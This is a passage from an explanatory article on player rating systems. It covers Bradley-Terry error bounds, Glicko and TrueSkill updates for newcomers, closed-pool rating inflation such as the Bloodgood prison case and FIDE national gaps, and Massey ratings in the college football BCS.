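These theorems concern the worst error among all players, a much stricter standard than the average error. Han, Xu and Chen (2020), in *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks*, point out that a small average error doesn't guarantee that any particular player's estimate is accurate. If one player in 1,000 is off by 500 points and the rest are exactly right, the root-mean-square error is only about 16 points. They proved a similar worst-error result for a wider family of models, including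 some that allow draws and some based on the normal curve.

### A result for lopsided schedules

Much of this theory assumes that all pairs are equally likely to meet, or that players have similar numbers of games. Real schedules are lopsided. In October 2026, Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, proved a bound for fixed schedules without any such balance condition. With high probability, it holds for every pair of players at once:

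error in the estimated gap ≤ C × [√(Rᵢⱼ log n) + (log n)²/λ₂]

The factor C depends on how widely the players' strengths vary. The first term is ordinary sampling noise, which depends on the effective resistance between the two players. The second term is the same for every pair. It contains the spectral gap λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian (the smallest is always zero). λ₂ is close to zero when only a few games link two large parts of the graph. It is 52.5 for one of the chess clubs alone, but about 0.02 for the two clubs joined by their single linking game. The theorem requires λ₂ to be much larger than (log n)², so it gives no guarantee for a schedule like that.

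The second term arises because the logistic function is curved, so errors in the opponents' estimated strengths don't cancel exactly and leave a small bias. In one of the paper's examples, two players 1.39 logits apart never meet, but each plays every member of a large field of equally strong opponents L times. With 2,046 opponents and L = 20, the standard error of the gap is 0.015 logits and the bias is about 0.0375. The bias is only 6.5 Elo points, but it is two and a half times the standard error, so a 95% interval would usually miss the true gap. Adding more opponents would shrink the standard error but not the bias, because each opponent's strength would still be estimated from 40 games.

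The same thing happens when a few players are far busier than the rest. Han, Luo and Xu simulated 8,192 players with about 68 opponents each, then raised the activity of 20 of them in steps until each had played about 80% of the field. The average error for pairs within this group fell from 0.34 to 0.039 logits, or from 59 to 7 Elo points. But the share of 95% intervals that contained the true gap fell substantially for these pairs, while it stayed near 95% for the others. The paper suggests that pairs of very busy players may need a correction for bias, which nobody has yet worked out for general schedules.

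### Forty-five years of tennis

The paper also applies the intervals to a real schedule, the men's professional (ATP) tennis matches of 1980 to 2024. Removing players with fewer than 20 matches and those who broke Ford's condition left 1,076 players and 124,005 matches. Only 11% of the possible pairs had met. Players had between 21 and 1,503 matches each, with a median of 146.

They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the real results, treated the fitted strengths as the truth, and simulated new results for the same matches 1,000 times. The standard errors of the gaps ranged from 17 to 111 Elo points, a factor of about seven, although the busiest player had 72 times as many matches as the least busy. They then checked the 95% intervals for nine pairs with low, middling and high resistance, including four pairs that had never met. The intervals contained the true gap 93.6% to 96.4% of the time.

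This is good evidence that effective resistance gives the right error margins for indirect comparisons on an uneven schedule. It also suggests that the general bound can be far too pessimistic. The bound's spectral-gap term, without its logarithms, came to 0.49 logits, larger than most of the standard errors. The error this term is meant to cover was only 1.6% to 10.3% of the standard error for the nine pairs.

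The simulation could not test the model, because the model generated the simulated results. It also used a fixed schedule, whereas in a knockout tournament earlier results determine who plays whom. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) notes, for a related model, that the distribution of errors changes when earlier answers determine later comparisons.

A more serious problem is that the model gives each player one strength for an entire career. The 2020 paper by Han and Ye's team opens with the question of whether Roger Federer was better than John McEnroe. The two never met on tour, but both played Andre Agassi, who beat McEnroe at Wimbledon in 1992 and lost to Federer in the US Open final of 2005. Comparing them through Agassi assumes that he was equally strong at 22 and at 35. The effective resistance does not include the error from this assumption, and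 more matches would not remove that error.

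## How do Glicko and TrueSkill rate someone after one or two games?

Calculating the effective resistance between two players requires the whole comparison graph. Chess servers and game companies have to update ratings after every game, so they mostly use a method that needs less computation. They store a standard deviation with each rating to show roughly how far off it may be. This matters most for newcomers. Under Elo's rule, a newcomer who starts at 1500 and wins one game can end up with the same 1520 rating as a veteran of a thousand games.

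### Glicko's rating deviation

The statistician Mark Glickman invented the Glicko system in the mid-1990s. It describes each player's strength with a normal distribution, whose mean is the rating r and whose standard deviation is the rating deviation, or RD. A newcomer usually starts with r = 1500 and RD = 350, which assumes that 95% of newcomers have strengths between about 810 and 2190. This prior is slightly weaker than the one in Colley's method, whose two fictitious ties correspond to a deviation of 315 points.

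The update starts with the opponent, whose strength is also uncertain. In the Bradley–Terry model, a game behaves as if luck added a random amount, with a standard deviation of 315 points, to the gap in strength. Uncertainty about the opponent adds to this randomness, so Glicko shrinks the rating gap by a factor g before working out the expected score:

g = 315 / √(315² + RDₒ²)

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(r − rₒ)/400))

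Here rₒ and RDₒ are the opponent's rating and deviation. The value of g is 0.99 against a well-established opponent with a deviation of 50 and 0.67 against a newcomer with a deviation of 350.

The next step combines the result with the prior. Take the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood, as a function of the player's strength. At the old rating, its slope is qg(s − E), where s is the score and q = ln 10 / 400 converts points to logits. The prior adds nothing to the slope because it is flat at its own peak. The curvature has two parts, 1/RD² from the prior and q²g²E(1 − E) from the game, which is the information of the previous section reduced by g². If the curve were a parabola, its peak would lie at a distance of slope divided by curvature from the old rating. This gives Glicko's update:

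1/RD′² = 1/RD² + q²g²E(1 − E)

r′ = r + RD′² × qg(s − E)

When a player has several games in one rating period, such as a month, Glicko adds up the game terms in both formulas.

### Two newcomers play a game

If two newcomers meet under Glicko, both rated 1500 with a deviation of 350, the expected score is 0.5 and g, the discount for uncertainty about the opponent's rating, is 0.67. The prior contributes 8.16 millionths to the curvature and the game adds 3.71, for a total of 11.87 millionths. Each player's new deviation is one over the square root of that total, or 290 points. The winner gains 162 points to reach 1662, and the loser drops to 1338. Elo's rule with K = 40 would have moved them to 1520 and 1480.

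Glicko therefore moves a newcomer eight times as far as Elo does, but also records that the new rating is very uncertain. The winner's 95% interval still runs from about 1090 to 2230. If the winner then beats another newcomer, the rating rises to 1750 and the deviation falls to 256.

The formulas approximate the curve with a parabola, which works well here. An exact calculation from the same prior gives the winner an average strength of 1668 and a deviation of 307.

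The deviation also changes what the ratings predict. Under the ordinary Elo formula, the 324-point gap between the two players would give the winner an 87% chance in a rematch. *GLICKO-BOOST*, Glickman's paper on a later version of the system, uses a formula that combines the two deviations into one of 410 points and shrinks the gap accordingly. This lowers the chance to 76%, the same as in the exact calculation. Predictions based on the ratings alone would therefore be far too confident.

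An established opponent makes the game more informative for the newcomer. A newcomer who beats a player rated 1500 with a deviation of 50 gains 175 points and ends with a deviation of 248. The opponent loses only about 5 points, because one loss to an unknown player is weak evidence compared with a long record.

The starting deviation strongly affects how far the first game moves a newcomer's rating, and 350 is only a convention. Glickman found that 250 gave the best predictions for a chess forecasting contest. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* found that 150 worked best for a server for the board game go.

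| Starting deviation | Winner's new rating | New deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1662 | 290 |
| 250 | 1607 | 218 |
| 150 | 1551 | 140 |

The same win raises a player's rating by 162 points in one system and 51 in another. One game isn't enough to tell which is right, but an operator with records of many past newcomers can estimate how widely their strengths vary.

### When a player stops playing

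Without new games, a player's current strength becomes less certain. After each rating period, Glicko adds a constant to the variance:

new RD = √(RD² + c²)

Glicko caps the deviation at 350, the value for an unknown player. On Coulom's go data, Glicko predicted best when the variance grew by 20 squared points per day. At that rate, without play, a deviation of 50 rises to 99 after a year and reaches 350 after more than 16 years.

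This growth also keeps active players' ratings from freezing. Without it, the deviation would shrink towards zero as the games added up, and an improving player's rating would hardly move. *TrueSkill*, described below, is a similar system. *Allowing the skills to vary*, a textbook account of it, reports that when the model had no such growth, some beta testers' ratings stuck at low values from their early games.

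### Volatility and how players farmed it

Glicko uses the same c for everyone, although some players improve in sudden bursts and others hardly change for years. Glicko-2 replaces c with a separate volatility for each player. *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) explains that a run of results that doesn't fit the rating may mean the player's strength has changed. The uncertainty then rises and the rating moves faster until the results become consistent again.

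Volatility does very little for a first game. In an example in R Documentation's *glicko2*, every player has a volatility of 0.06 logits, or about 10 points per period. Combining that with a newcomer's deviation of 350 raises the deviation by less than a point. Volatility is mainly useful for someone with a long record and a small deviation who suddenly starts winning.

But the volatility measure also rewards players for losing on purpose. Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, describe how this worked in the mobile game Pokémon Go, which used Glicko-2, and on TopCoder, a programming contest site with a similar volatility measure. A player first raised their volatility by alternating between very strong and very weak performances. When they then competed honestly for a while, the high volatility magnified every gain, and they could end up with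 a higher rating than by playing honestly throughout. Others had discovered the trick before Ebtekar and Liu.

In Glicko-2, a bad result lowers a player's rating but can also increase the size of later gains, so a player can sometimes end up with a higher rating by having done worse. Elo-MMR also lets inconsistent players' ratings move faster, but it rules out this exploit. The paper that introduced Elo-MMR proves that, if everything else stays the same, a better placing in any past contest can never lower a player's current rating.

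Glickman's contest entry, Glicko-boost, instead raises the deviation only after an unusually good month. In his example, a player rated 2075 scores 5½ out of 6 against opponents rated between 2250 and 2300. The system raises the player's deviation from 120 to 153 and rates the games again, which brings the player to 2330 instead of 2265. A bad month cannot raise the deviation directly, but someone who loses on purpose will find it easier to have an unusually good month later.

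Ratings also depend on how often a system updates them. Glickman designed his systems to rate all the games in a period together. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, a post on the chess site Lichess, criticises the site for applying the formulas one game at a time and says ratings swing too much after upsets.

### TrueSkill

Many games on Microsoft's Xbox Live service had teams, or eight players competing at once, which neither Elo nor Glicko could handle directly. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) kept Glicko's normal distribution for each player's skill, with a mean μ and a deviation σ. A newcomer starts at μ = 25 and σ = 8.33. In each game, a player's performance equals their skill plus a random amount with a standard deviation β of 4.17. The best performance wins, and two performances within a set margin of each other count as a draw.

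For a first game between two newcomers in which draws are impossible, the difference between their performances has a variance of

c² = 2β² + σ² + σ² = 173.6

and a standard deviation c of 13.18. Before the game, the expected difference is zero. The result shows that the winner's performance was higher, and a normal variable with mean zero that is known to be positive has an average of 0.798 standard deviations. TrueSkill moves each mean by σ²/c times this number, which is 4.2. The winner goes to 29.2 and the loser to 20.8, and both deviations fall to 7.2. The exact distributions are no longer normal, so TrueSkill replaces each with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

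The winner's rating rises by a similar fraction of the starting deviation in both systems, 0.50 in TrueSkill and 0.46 in Glicko.

Xbox Live displayed μ − 3σ instead of the mean, μ. A newcomer starts at 25 − 3 × 8.33, which is 0. After the first game, the winner's displayed score is 7.6 and the loser's is −0.8. If the model is right, there is about one chance in 740 that a player's skill is lower than the displayed score. A veteran with a mean of 25 and a deviation of 1 has a score of 22, well above the newcomer with one win, although the newcomer's mean is higher. This keeps lucky beginners off the top of the leaderboard. A player's score can also rise just because they keep playing and their deviation falls.

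### Teams and free-for-alls

TrueSkill assumes that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. It represents the game as a factor graph, a network that links each skill to a performance, the performances to team totals, and the totals to the result. The algorithm passes messages, which are normal distributions, along these links. Messages from the skills first predict the difference between the two team totals. The result corrects this prediction, and messages in the opposite direction divide the correction among the players, with larger corrections for those with larger deviations. With three or more teams, the comparisons affect one another, so the algorithm repeats part of the process until the numbers converge.

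The table shows a newcomer's first win in several kinds of game when everyone else is new too. The eight-player figures come from an example by Microsoft Research, which also lists the minimum number of games each player needs before the system can identify their level.

| Game | Winner's mean | Winner's deviation | Minimum games per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | 29.2 | 7.2 | 12 |
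| Four against four | 27.1 | 8.1 | 46 |
| Eight against eight | 26.5 | 8.2 | 91 |
| Eight players, each for themselves | 36.8 | 5.7 | 3 |

A team result gives little information about any one player because it depends on all of them. The finishing order of eight individual players is much more informative because it compares each player with the seven others. The players in the middle have the smallest deviations, 4.9, because they have both beaten and lost to several opponents. The winner's skill is less certain because the result puts no upper limit on it.

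The minimums are theoretical because they treat every two-player game as one full bit of information. That would require the better player to win every time and the outcome to be a toss-up beforehand. In practice, Microsoft found that players needed two to three times as many games.

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of games from a test of the shooting game Halo 2. Over all one-against-one games, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner slightly less often than Elo (32.4% versus 33.2%). Elo did slightly better in small-team games, possibly because most of them were capture-the-flag games, where a team's skill may not be the sum of its members' skills. TrueSkill had a clearer advantage in finding even matches. Each system selected the fifth of the games that it rated closest, and the other system predicted the winners. In one-against-one games, Elo got 40.6% of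 TrueSkill's selection wrong, while TrueSkill got only 30.8% of Elo's selection wrong, so many of the games that Elo rated as even were quite predictable.

### What TrueSkill 2 added

The original TrueSkill uses only the finishing order. *TrueSkill 2* (Minka, Cleven and Zaykov, 2018) adds other information that a shooting game already records, such as how many opponents a player killed, how experienced they were, whether they joined with friends as a squad, and how often they quit. It also uses a player's skill in other modes of the same game, so someone new to one mode doesn't have to start from the general average.

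On past matches from Halo 5, *TrueSkill 2* predicted 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 52% for the original TrueSkill. This is a large gain, especially since matchmaking is designed to make games unpredictable. It comes from using more data on each game, while uncertainty is handled in much the same way. When a newcomer plays an eight-against-eight game, individual scores help separate their contribution from that of seven teammates, which is barely possible from the result alone.

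### How US Chess rates a newcomer

The US chess federation doesn't store a deviation, but its rules have a similar effect. Under Glickman and Thomas Doan's July 2025 specification, the federation first makes a provisional estimate of an unrated player's strength from whatever else it knows about them. If the player has no other rating, it uses age. The starting rating is 50 points per year of age up to 26, and 1300 for anyone older, so a ten-year-old starts at 500.

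If the player has ratings elsewhere, the federation takes a weighted average of them instead. It can use its own five other lists, which cover different time limits and online play, as well as converted FIDE and Canadian ratings. Each source counts as at most five or ten games' worth of evidence, and less if the rating is old. In Glickman and Doan's example, a 20-year-old woman enters her first online blitz tournament with ratings of 1759, 1643 and 1658 from three kinds of over-the-board chess. Her starting rating is 1702, compared with about 1000 if it were based on her age alone, and it counts as ten games' worth of evidence.

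The "effective number of games" in the formula for K is an indirect measure of certainty. It equals the number of games the player has played, up to a ceiling that depends on their rating: about 14 games at 1300, 20 at 1700 and 50 above 2355. Lower-rated players' strengths tend to change more quickly, so their old games are weaker evidence of how they play now, and their ratings continue to move more after each result, however many games they have played.

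A player's number of effective games corresponds closely to a rating deviation. If each effective game counts as one game between equals, twenty of them give a deviation of 78 points. Using this conversion in Glicko's update for evenly matched, well-established opponents gives a K-factor of 695 divided by the total number of effective and new games. The federation uses 800 instead of 695. But the number of effective games does not fall when a player is inactive, so the system treats the rating of someone who returns after ten years as just as certain as it was on the day they stopped.

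For players with eight or fewer games, or with only wins or only losses, the federation uses a separate formula. It replaces the logistic curve with a straight line:

expected score = ½ + (rating gap)/800

The expected score changes linearly with the rating gap but stays between 0 and 1, so it is exactly 1 when the player is rated at least 400 points above the opponent. The new rating is the one at which the expected total score equals the actual total. Earlier games count as draws against an opponent with the player's old rating. If the player has won every earlier game, they count as wins against an opponent rated 400 points below that old rating. If the player has lost every earlier game, they count as losses against an opponent rated 400 points above it.

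Because the line reaches 1 at a finite gap, a perfect record no longer requires an infinite rating. Many ratings may fit such a record equally well, and the formula then uses the one closest to its starting point. Suppose two adult newcomers, both starting at 1300, play a single game. The winner is then rated 1500 and the loser 1100. This 400-point gap is wider than Glicko's 324, but the formula doesn't give a deviation with it. If the winner then loses to an established player rated 1300, the winner's rating falls to about 1220.

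### Letting later games correct earlier ratings

Like Elo's rule, all of these systems leave old updates unrevised, though some make a limited correction within one period. The US federation and Glicko-boost both rate an event or a month twice, the second time with the opponents' updated ratings. In Glickman's example, a player with a very poor month falls from 2255 to 2051 on the first pass but only to 2075 on the second, because the opponents turned out to be stronger than their old ratings indicated.

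Statisticians call the one-way approach filtering. Smoothing also uses later results to revise earlier estimates. Landfried and Mocskos (2025), in *TrueSkill Through Time*, show the difference with three players whose skills do not change. Player a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, so by symmetry their ratings should be equal. With starting means of 0 and deviations of 6, TrueSkill puts a at −2.7 and the other two slightly above 0 because of the order of the games. TrueSkill Through Time, which goes over the games repeatedly, puts all three at 0.

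*TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2008) introduced this method for the history of chess. The model gives each player a separate skill for each year and assumes that skill changes only gradually from one year to the next. The algorithm passes forwards and then backwards through the years, repeating until the estimates stop changing. Before it uses a game again, it removes that game's previous effect so that no result counts twice. It processed 3.5 million games from between 1850 and 2006 in less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer of the time.

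The estimates for Bobby Fischer show the effect of the backward pass. The uncertainty about his strength grows after 1972, when he stopped playing, then shrinks as 1992 approaches, because he played a rematch with Boris Spassky that year. A forward-only system would have been most uncertain just before the rematch. A model like this can also give Andre Agassi different strengths at 22 and 35, which the single-strength model in the previous section could not.

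Coulom's Whole-History Rating, or WHR, applies the same idea to the Bradley–Terry model, with strengths that can change from day to day. It searches for the rating histories that make all the results and day-to-day changes most probable together. After each new game, it updates the two players' entire histories in less than a millisecond, and it updates everyone else's from time to time.

Coulom tuned six methods on 727,000 games from the go server and tested them on the next 2.3 million. Each method's score is the share of test games in which it predicted the winner.

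| Method | How it uses past games | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | Keeps only a rating | 55.12% |
| Glicko | Keeps a rating and a deviation | 55.52% |
| TrueSkill | Keeps a mean and a deviation | 55.54% |
| Bayeselo | Refits all games, with one fixed strength per player | 55.67% |
| Decayed history | Refits all games, with less weight on old ones | 55.70% |
| WHR | Refits all games, with changing strengths | 55.79% |

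With so many test games, even a difference of 0.09 percentage points is statistically significant, but the differences are small in practice. WHR predicted about one more game in 150 correctly than Elo did, and about one more in 370 than Glicko did. The server arranged even matches, which left little for any method to predict. Storing a deviation, as Glicko does, accounted for more than half of WHR's improvement over Elo.

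More surprisingly, Bayeselo beat Glicko and TrueSkill even though it assumes that players don't improve, and many players on the server were beginners who did. On this data, reinterpreting old results helped more than tracking changes in skill. Coulom did not report newcomers' games separately, so the comparison doesn't show how much each method helps in a player's first few games, where the differences could be larger.

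### What one deviation per player leaves out

In Coulom's example, two players, A and B, join at the same time and play many games against each other but none against anyone else. These games show how strong they are relative to each other, but not relative to everyone else. If A then plays established opponents and gains 200 points, B should gain about 200 as well. Glicko and TrueSkill leave B's rating unchanged, but WHR raises it because it still uses the games between A and B.

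The deviations are misleading too. Suppose A and B start at 1500 with deviations of 350 and play each other a hundred times within a few days, taking turns winning. If Glicko updates after each game, it gives each of them a deviation of about 36 points. But these games contain no information about the average of the two strengths, which still has a standard deviation of 350/√2, or 247 points, so each player's true deviation is about 248. The correlation between their errors is 0.99, so if one is 200 points better than their rating, the other almost certainly is too. Glicko can't record this correlation because it only stores a separate deviation for each player.

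Revising past ratings does not fix this by itself. In the example with three players who each win one game and lose one, TrueSkill Through Time gives each a deviation of 2.4, and Landfried and Mocskos count the lower uncertainty as an advantage over TrueSkill. But games among the three provide no information about their average skill, which has a standard deviation of 6/√3, or about 3.5, under the starting assumptions. Each player's true deviation must be at least that large, so TrueSkill Through Time gives the right ratings but understates their uncertainty. WHR makes a similar simplification by calculating each player's uncertainty as if the opponents' ratings were known exactly.

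According to *A state-space perspective on modelling and inference for online skill rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2024), treating players' skills as independent in this way is nearly universal because it keeps the calculations manageable. The go server had 213,426 players, so a complete system would have to track correlations for about 23 billion pairs.

The approximation does little harm when players mix widely, since errors shared by a few of them then have little effect on the rest. It fails when a whole group is rated too high or too low. In the previous section's two chess clubs, joined by a single game, each player has about 200 games against clubmates, and Glicko would give each of them a deviation of about 25 points. Combining two such deviations gives an error of 35 points for the gap between any two players. That is almost exactly right for two clubmates, but for players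 from different clubs the games alone leave an error of about 351 points.

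## What happens when groups of players seldom meet?

Real chess comes close to the invented case of two clubs joined by a single game. People mostly play in their own school, town or country, and a group whose members mostly play one another forms a rating pool. Ratings within a pool can be very accurate relative to one another, but if they are all 300 points too high, no game between members can reveal the error. The error matters as soon as a federation ranks those members on the same list as everybody else.

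### The prisoner who reached 2700

In 1996 one of the highest-rated chess players in the United States was Claude Bloodgood, who was serving a life sentence in a Virginia prison. Grinberg, in *Killer Bloodgood*, lists his ratings from the US Chess Federation's annual lists as 1873 in 1978 and 2386 in 1993, although the federation has no record of any games in between. His prison resumed rated tournaments in early 1994, and over the next five years he played 3,174 games in 699 of them. By the end of 1996 his rating was 2712. *Claude Frizzel Bloodgood*, a biography on Chessgames, ranks him second in the country that year, behind Gata Kamsky, who had just played a match for the world title.

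That was high enough for an invitation to the US Championship. According to USCF's *Proceedings of the 0296 Policy Board Meeting* (1996), the federation chose players by the average of their current and peak ratings, and required only ten rated games in the past year, against any opponents.

A few outsiders did play Bloodgood at prison tournaments, and those whom Grinberg knew thought he played like a 1700. This is hearsay, but even if it is right, the prison ratings could have been consistent with one another. Bloodgood won about 91% of his games, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 points over his usual opponents. A 1900 player among 1500 players would score as well as a 2700 player among 2300 players. Several other inmates had master ratings, which start at 2200, so the most likely error is that the whole pool was rated too high.

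### How points entered the prison

When two established players have the same K-factor, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses. Games between them can't raise the average rating in a closed pool, so the extra points must come from somewhere else.

Newcomers are one source of rating inflation in an isolated group, such as prison inmates. The USCF's old formula for first ratings counted a loss as a performance 400 points below the opponent's rating, and a win as one 400 points above it. A beginner who lost every game to inmates rated 2300 therefore started at 1900. If he belonged at 1500 on the prison's own scale, his rating would fall by 400 points as he kept losing, and the other prisoners would gain those points. They would keep them if he then gave up chess. Ten such beginners would add 4,000 points, or 100 for each of forty regular players, and the next beginners would start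 higher because their opponents' ratings had risen.

Many of Bloodgood's opponents were beginners he had taught himself. Under the formula, their ratings could even rise when they lost. A newcomer with a provisional rating of 1200 who lost to a 2300 player had a performance of 1900 averaged into his rating.

Rating floors were another source. The federation did not let a player's rating fall below a personal minimum, so when a player at the floor lost a game, the winner gained points but the loser lost none. The Policy Board's minutes of February 1996 describe matches and "private" round robins that used players at their floors to raise particular people's ratings, though the minutes name nobody. A third source was a rounding rule, which the USCF kept until 2014, that changed every rating by at least one point per event. If the rule already applied in the 1990s, a player like Bloodgood, who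 entered 699 tournaments, could have gained a point from each tiny one he played against much weaker opponents.

Whether he also cheated is disputed. His accusers say that prisoners deliberately lost to a newcomer to inflate the newcomer's rating, and that the newcomer then lost to Bloodgood. Grinberg thinks some manipulation is likely, since Bloodgood had once been the Virginia federation's rating statistician and knew how the system worked. Bloodgood denied it. He said he had played the only opponents available and had written to the federation to warn it about inflation in closed pools. In a note to Bloodgood's openings book, *The Tactical Grob*, the publisher, Ishi Press, also calls the games legitimate and blames the system.

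Honest games against a steady supply of beginners would also have raised the prison's ratings, so nobody had to lose on purpose. That doesn't prove Bloodgood innocent, and neither explanation accounts for the about 500 points he gained between 1978 and 1993 without any recorded games.

### What the federation changed

In February 1996 the Policy Board abolished floors below 1400. It also temporarily barred players from gaining points against anyone at a floor in matches and round robins. Lieberman (1996), in *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings*, reports that in August the delegates repealed this ban but lowered the remaining floors by 100 points, and excluded prison members' ratings from the Top 50 lists and from invitations. The board ended the rule that could let a player benefit from losing, and allowed the executive director to revise any player's rating.

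In the agenda for that meeting, the ratings committee had also proposed a rule for prison members who became regular members (USCF, 1996). The federation would treat such a player's rating as if it were based on a single game. This is a sensible way to handle a closed pool, because it lets the rating change quickly once the player meets outsiders.

Today's rules also limit what a player can gain from one opponent. Glickman and Doan write that a rating can change by at most 50 points in a match, and that the net change from matches can be at most 100 points in 180 days and 200 in three years. A match can be rated only if both players have established ratings and those ratings are at most 400 points apart. However, Glickman (2025), in *Ratings Committee Report*, found that the office had been rating matches that involved players without established ratings, often because the matches were part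 of larger events.

These limits slow rating changes in a closed pool and keep its ratings from determining who plays for a title, but only games against outsiders can show how strong its members are.

### India and Germany

National pools are far larger and less isolated, but they can have the same problem. In 2023 FIDE debated a plan to raise all ratings below 2000. Tarjei Svensen (2024), in *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*, describes a reply by Otto Milvang, a Norwegian arbiter on FIDE's Technical Commission. Milvang called ratings in many places "closed ecosystems" that develop differently from country to country. The mean rating was 1803 in Germany and 1298 in India, and he said nobody could tell whether the difference was real or artificial.

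Much of the 505-point gap could be real. A country where many children and beginners have FIDE ratings will have a low average even if every rating is correct. But the same figures could arise if Indian players were stronger than their ratings, for example because many of them were improving juniors who took points mainly from one another. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether an Indian and a German who are both rated 1500 would score 50% against each other, and only games that link the two countries, directly or through others, can show that.

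FIDE's plan, which took effect in March 2024, couldn't correct this kind of mismatch because it raised every 1500-rated player to 1700, whatever their country.

Later evidence suggests that at least some of the mismatch is real. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (2025) compares the FIDE list of June 2025 with the Universal Rating System (URS), a separate list that combines games at different speeds. Among federations with at least 500 players on both lists, it finds that URS rates players from some countries above their FIDE ratings and those from others below. In its main example, a Sri Lankan and a Dane who are both rated 1800 by FIDE differ widely in strength. The article also reports that of about 20 Indian players rated below 2000 at the 2024 Sitges tournament in Spain, only one finished below their starting rank.

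Neither comparison is conclusive. URS estimates the gaps between countries from much the same sparse international games. The Indian players in Sitges were not a random sample. Families are more likely to pay for a trip to Spain if a child is improving fast, and such children are underrated everywhere. The cause is also disputed. The grandmaster and economist David Smerdon blames the cost of submitting tournaments to FIDE, which leaves poorer federations with too few rated events. The article attributes the problem more to how many active juniors a country has.

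### Conferences in college football

In American college football, the schedule creates the pools. A team in the top division plays about a dozen games a season, usually eight or nine of them against teams in its own conference, a league of around a dozen universities. Most of the other games are in September, and one is often against a team from a lower division. Teams from two different conferences may play each other only a few times a year, usually at the stronger team's stadium.

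Kenneth Massey, then a student at Bluefield College in Virginia, worked out a rating method for this sport in 1997. He looked for ratings whose differences match the margins of victory as closely as possible, in the sense that the squared errors have the smallest sum. The result is one equation per team:

nᵢrᵢ − (sum of the opponents' ratings, one for each game) = points scored − points conceded

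Here nᵢ is the number of games. The left-hand side is Lr, the Laplacian of the comparison graph times the ratings, which also appears in Colley's equations. Dividing by nᵢ gives

rating = average margin + average rating of the opponents

A team that wins by an average of 10 points against opponents with an average rating of 5 is therefore rated 15. The opponents' average rating measures the strength of the team's schedule. It depends on how those opponents did against their own opponents, and so on through the whole graph. The ratings are unique, apart from their overall level, as long as the graph is connected.

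### What one common average assumes

Suppose two conferences, North and South, have three teams each. In each conference, the first team beats the second by 7 points and the third by 14, and the second beats the third by 7. Massey's method rates the three teams at +7, 0 and −7 relative to their conference's average. These results would be the same if the North were 20 points stronger than the South, or 20 points weaker.

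One can still get a single list by pulling every rating towards a common average, as the priors and fictitious games described earlier do. In Massey's method, this means adding λ × (sum of the squared ratings) to the sum of squared errors. A larger λ makes the pull stronger, and λ = 1 has the same effect as giving each team one tied game against an average opponent. For any λ above zero, the equations have a unique solution, in which the two conferences have the same average rating.

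The reason is that every game inside a conference adds as much to one member's total margin as it takes from another's. When we add up the equations for all the teams in the North, the games cancel out and leave

λ × (sum of the North's ratings) = 0

The South's ratings sum to zero for the same reason, so its champion ties with the North's. The Bradley–Terry model with a normal prior gives the same result because each internal game adds one actual win and one expected win to a conference's total. The conferences' equal average ratings are therefore an assumption that games within each conference can't test. The same would be true of preference labels that fall into unconnected groups.

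Now let the last team in the North beat the champion of the South by 6 points.

| Pull towards the common average | North's lead without the cross game | North's lead with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | undetermined | 20 points |
| λ = 0.1 | 0 | 16.1 points |
| λ = 1 | 0 | 5.5 points |

Without any pull, the North's average rating is 20 points above the South's, because the North's last team is 7 below its conference average, the South's champion is 7 above its own, and the North's team still won by 6. With λ = 1, this lead shrinks by almost three quarters, because the pull acts on all six teams and only the one game between the conferences counteracts it.

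A better method pulls each team's rating towards the average of its own conference and uses games between conferences to determine the two averages. With the same strength of pull, the North leads by 16.5 points. Without the game between the conferences, this method correctly leaves the lead undetermined.

The 20-point lead still warrants some caution. If the margin of a game typically misses its expected value by 15 points, the lead has a standard error of about 18. A forecaster might reasonably assume that conferences are unlikely to differ by much, or use results from earlier seasons. But that is a separate assumption, and we can't use the spread of teams within a conference to decide how strong it should be.

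### The dispute over the Bowl Championship Series

From 1998 to 2013, the Bowl Championship Series (BCS) combined computer ratings like these with human polls to choose the two teams for the national championship game. From 2004 on, two polls and a computer average each counted for a third. The computer average used six rankings, including versions of Massey's and Colley's, and left out each team's best and worst positions.

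The earlier formula also had a separate term for schedule strength, although the computer rankings already accounted for it. In 2003 Southern California was first in both polls but third in the BCS standings, so Oklahoma and Louisiana State played for the title. The 2004 revision dropped the term.

Two years before that, the BCS had told the rankers to ignore margins of victory, so that teams would have no reason to run up the score. Massey supplied a version without them. But ignoring margins also made each game between conferences less informative, because a narrow loss to a champion now counted the same as a heavy one.

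The longest argument was about unbeaten teams from the smaller conferences. Utah won all its regular-season games in 2004 and 2008, and TCU did in 2009 and 2010, but neither played for the title in those years. Critics such as Gordon Gee, the president of Ohio State University, said teams like these had easy schedules. The teams' supporters answered that the leading teams avoided playing them. Better formulas couldn't have settled this, because unbeaten records in weak and strong conferences look the same until teams from those conferences play each other.

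The major bowls, played after the two finalists had been chosen, provided a few of the missing games. Teams from the smaller conferences played teams from the larger ones in six BCS bowls and won four, including Utah's 31–17 win over Alabama in January 2009. These results are good evidence that the smaller conferences' best teams belonged among the leading teams, but much weaker evidence about the rest of those conferences, because only the best teams received invitations.

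### Games between groups

The obvious fix is to arrange more games between groups, preferably with many different players from each group. If the same two players play all of these games, every comparison between the groups depends on how well the games within each group place those two relative to the other members.

How a federation uses the results also matters. If a whole country is underrated by 200 points and twenty of its players go abroad, Elo's rule raises the ratings of those twenty and lowers those of their opponents. Some of the gained points later reach the players who stayed at home, as the travellers lose games to them, but this is slow. Refitting all the games, as in Coulom's Whole-History Rating, would raise the ratings of everyone in the country at once.

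### Players who belong to both groups

Groups of players who lived at different times could never meet. Arpad Elo calculated ratings for players back to the middle of the nineteenth century, and he linked the generations through people who had played in both, including Adolf Anderssen, Louis Paulsen and Ignatz Kolisch.

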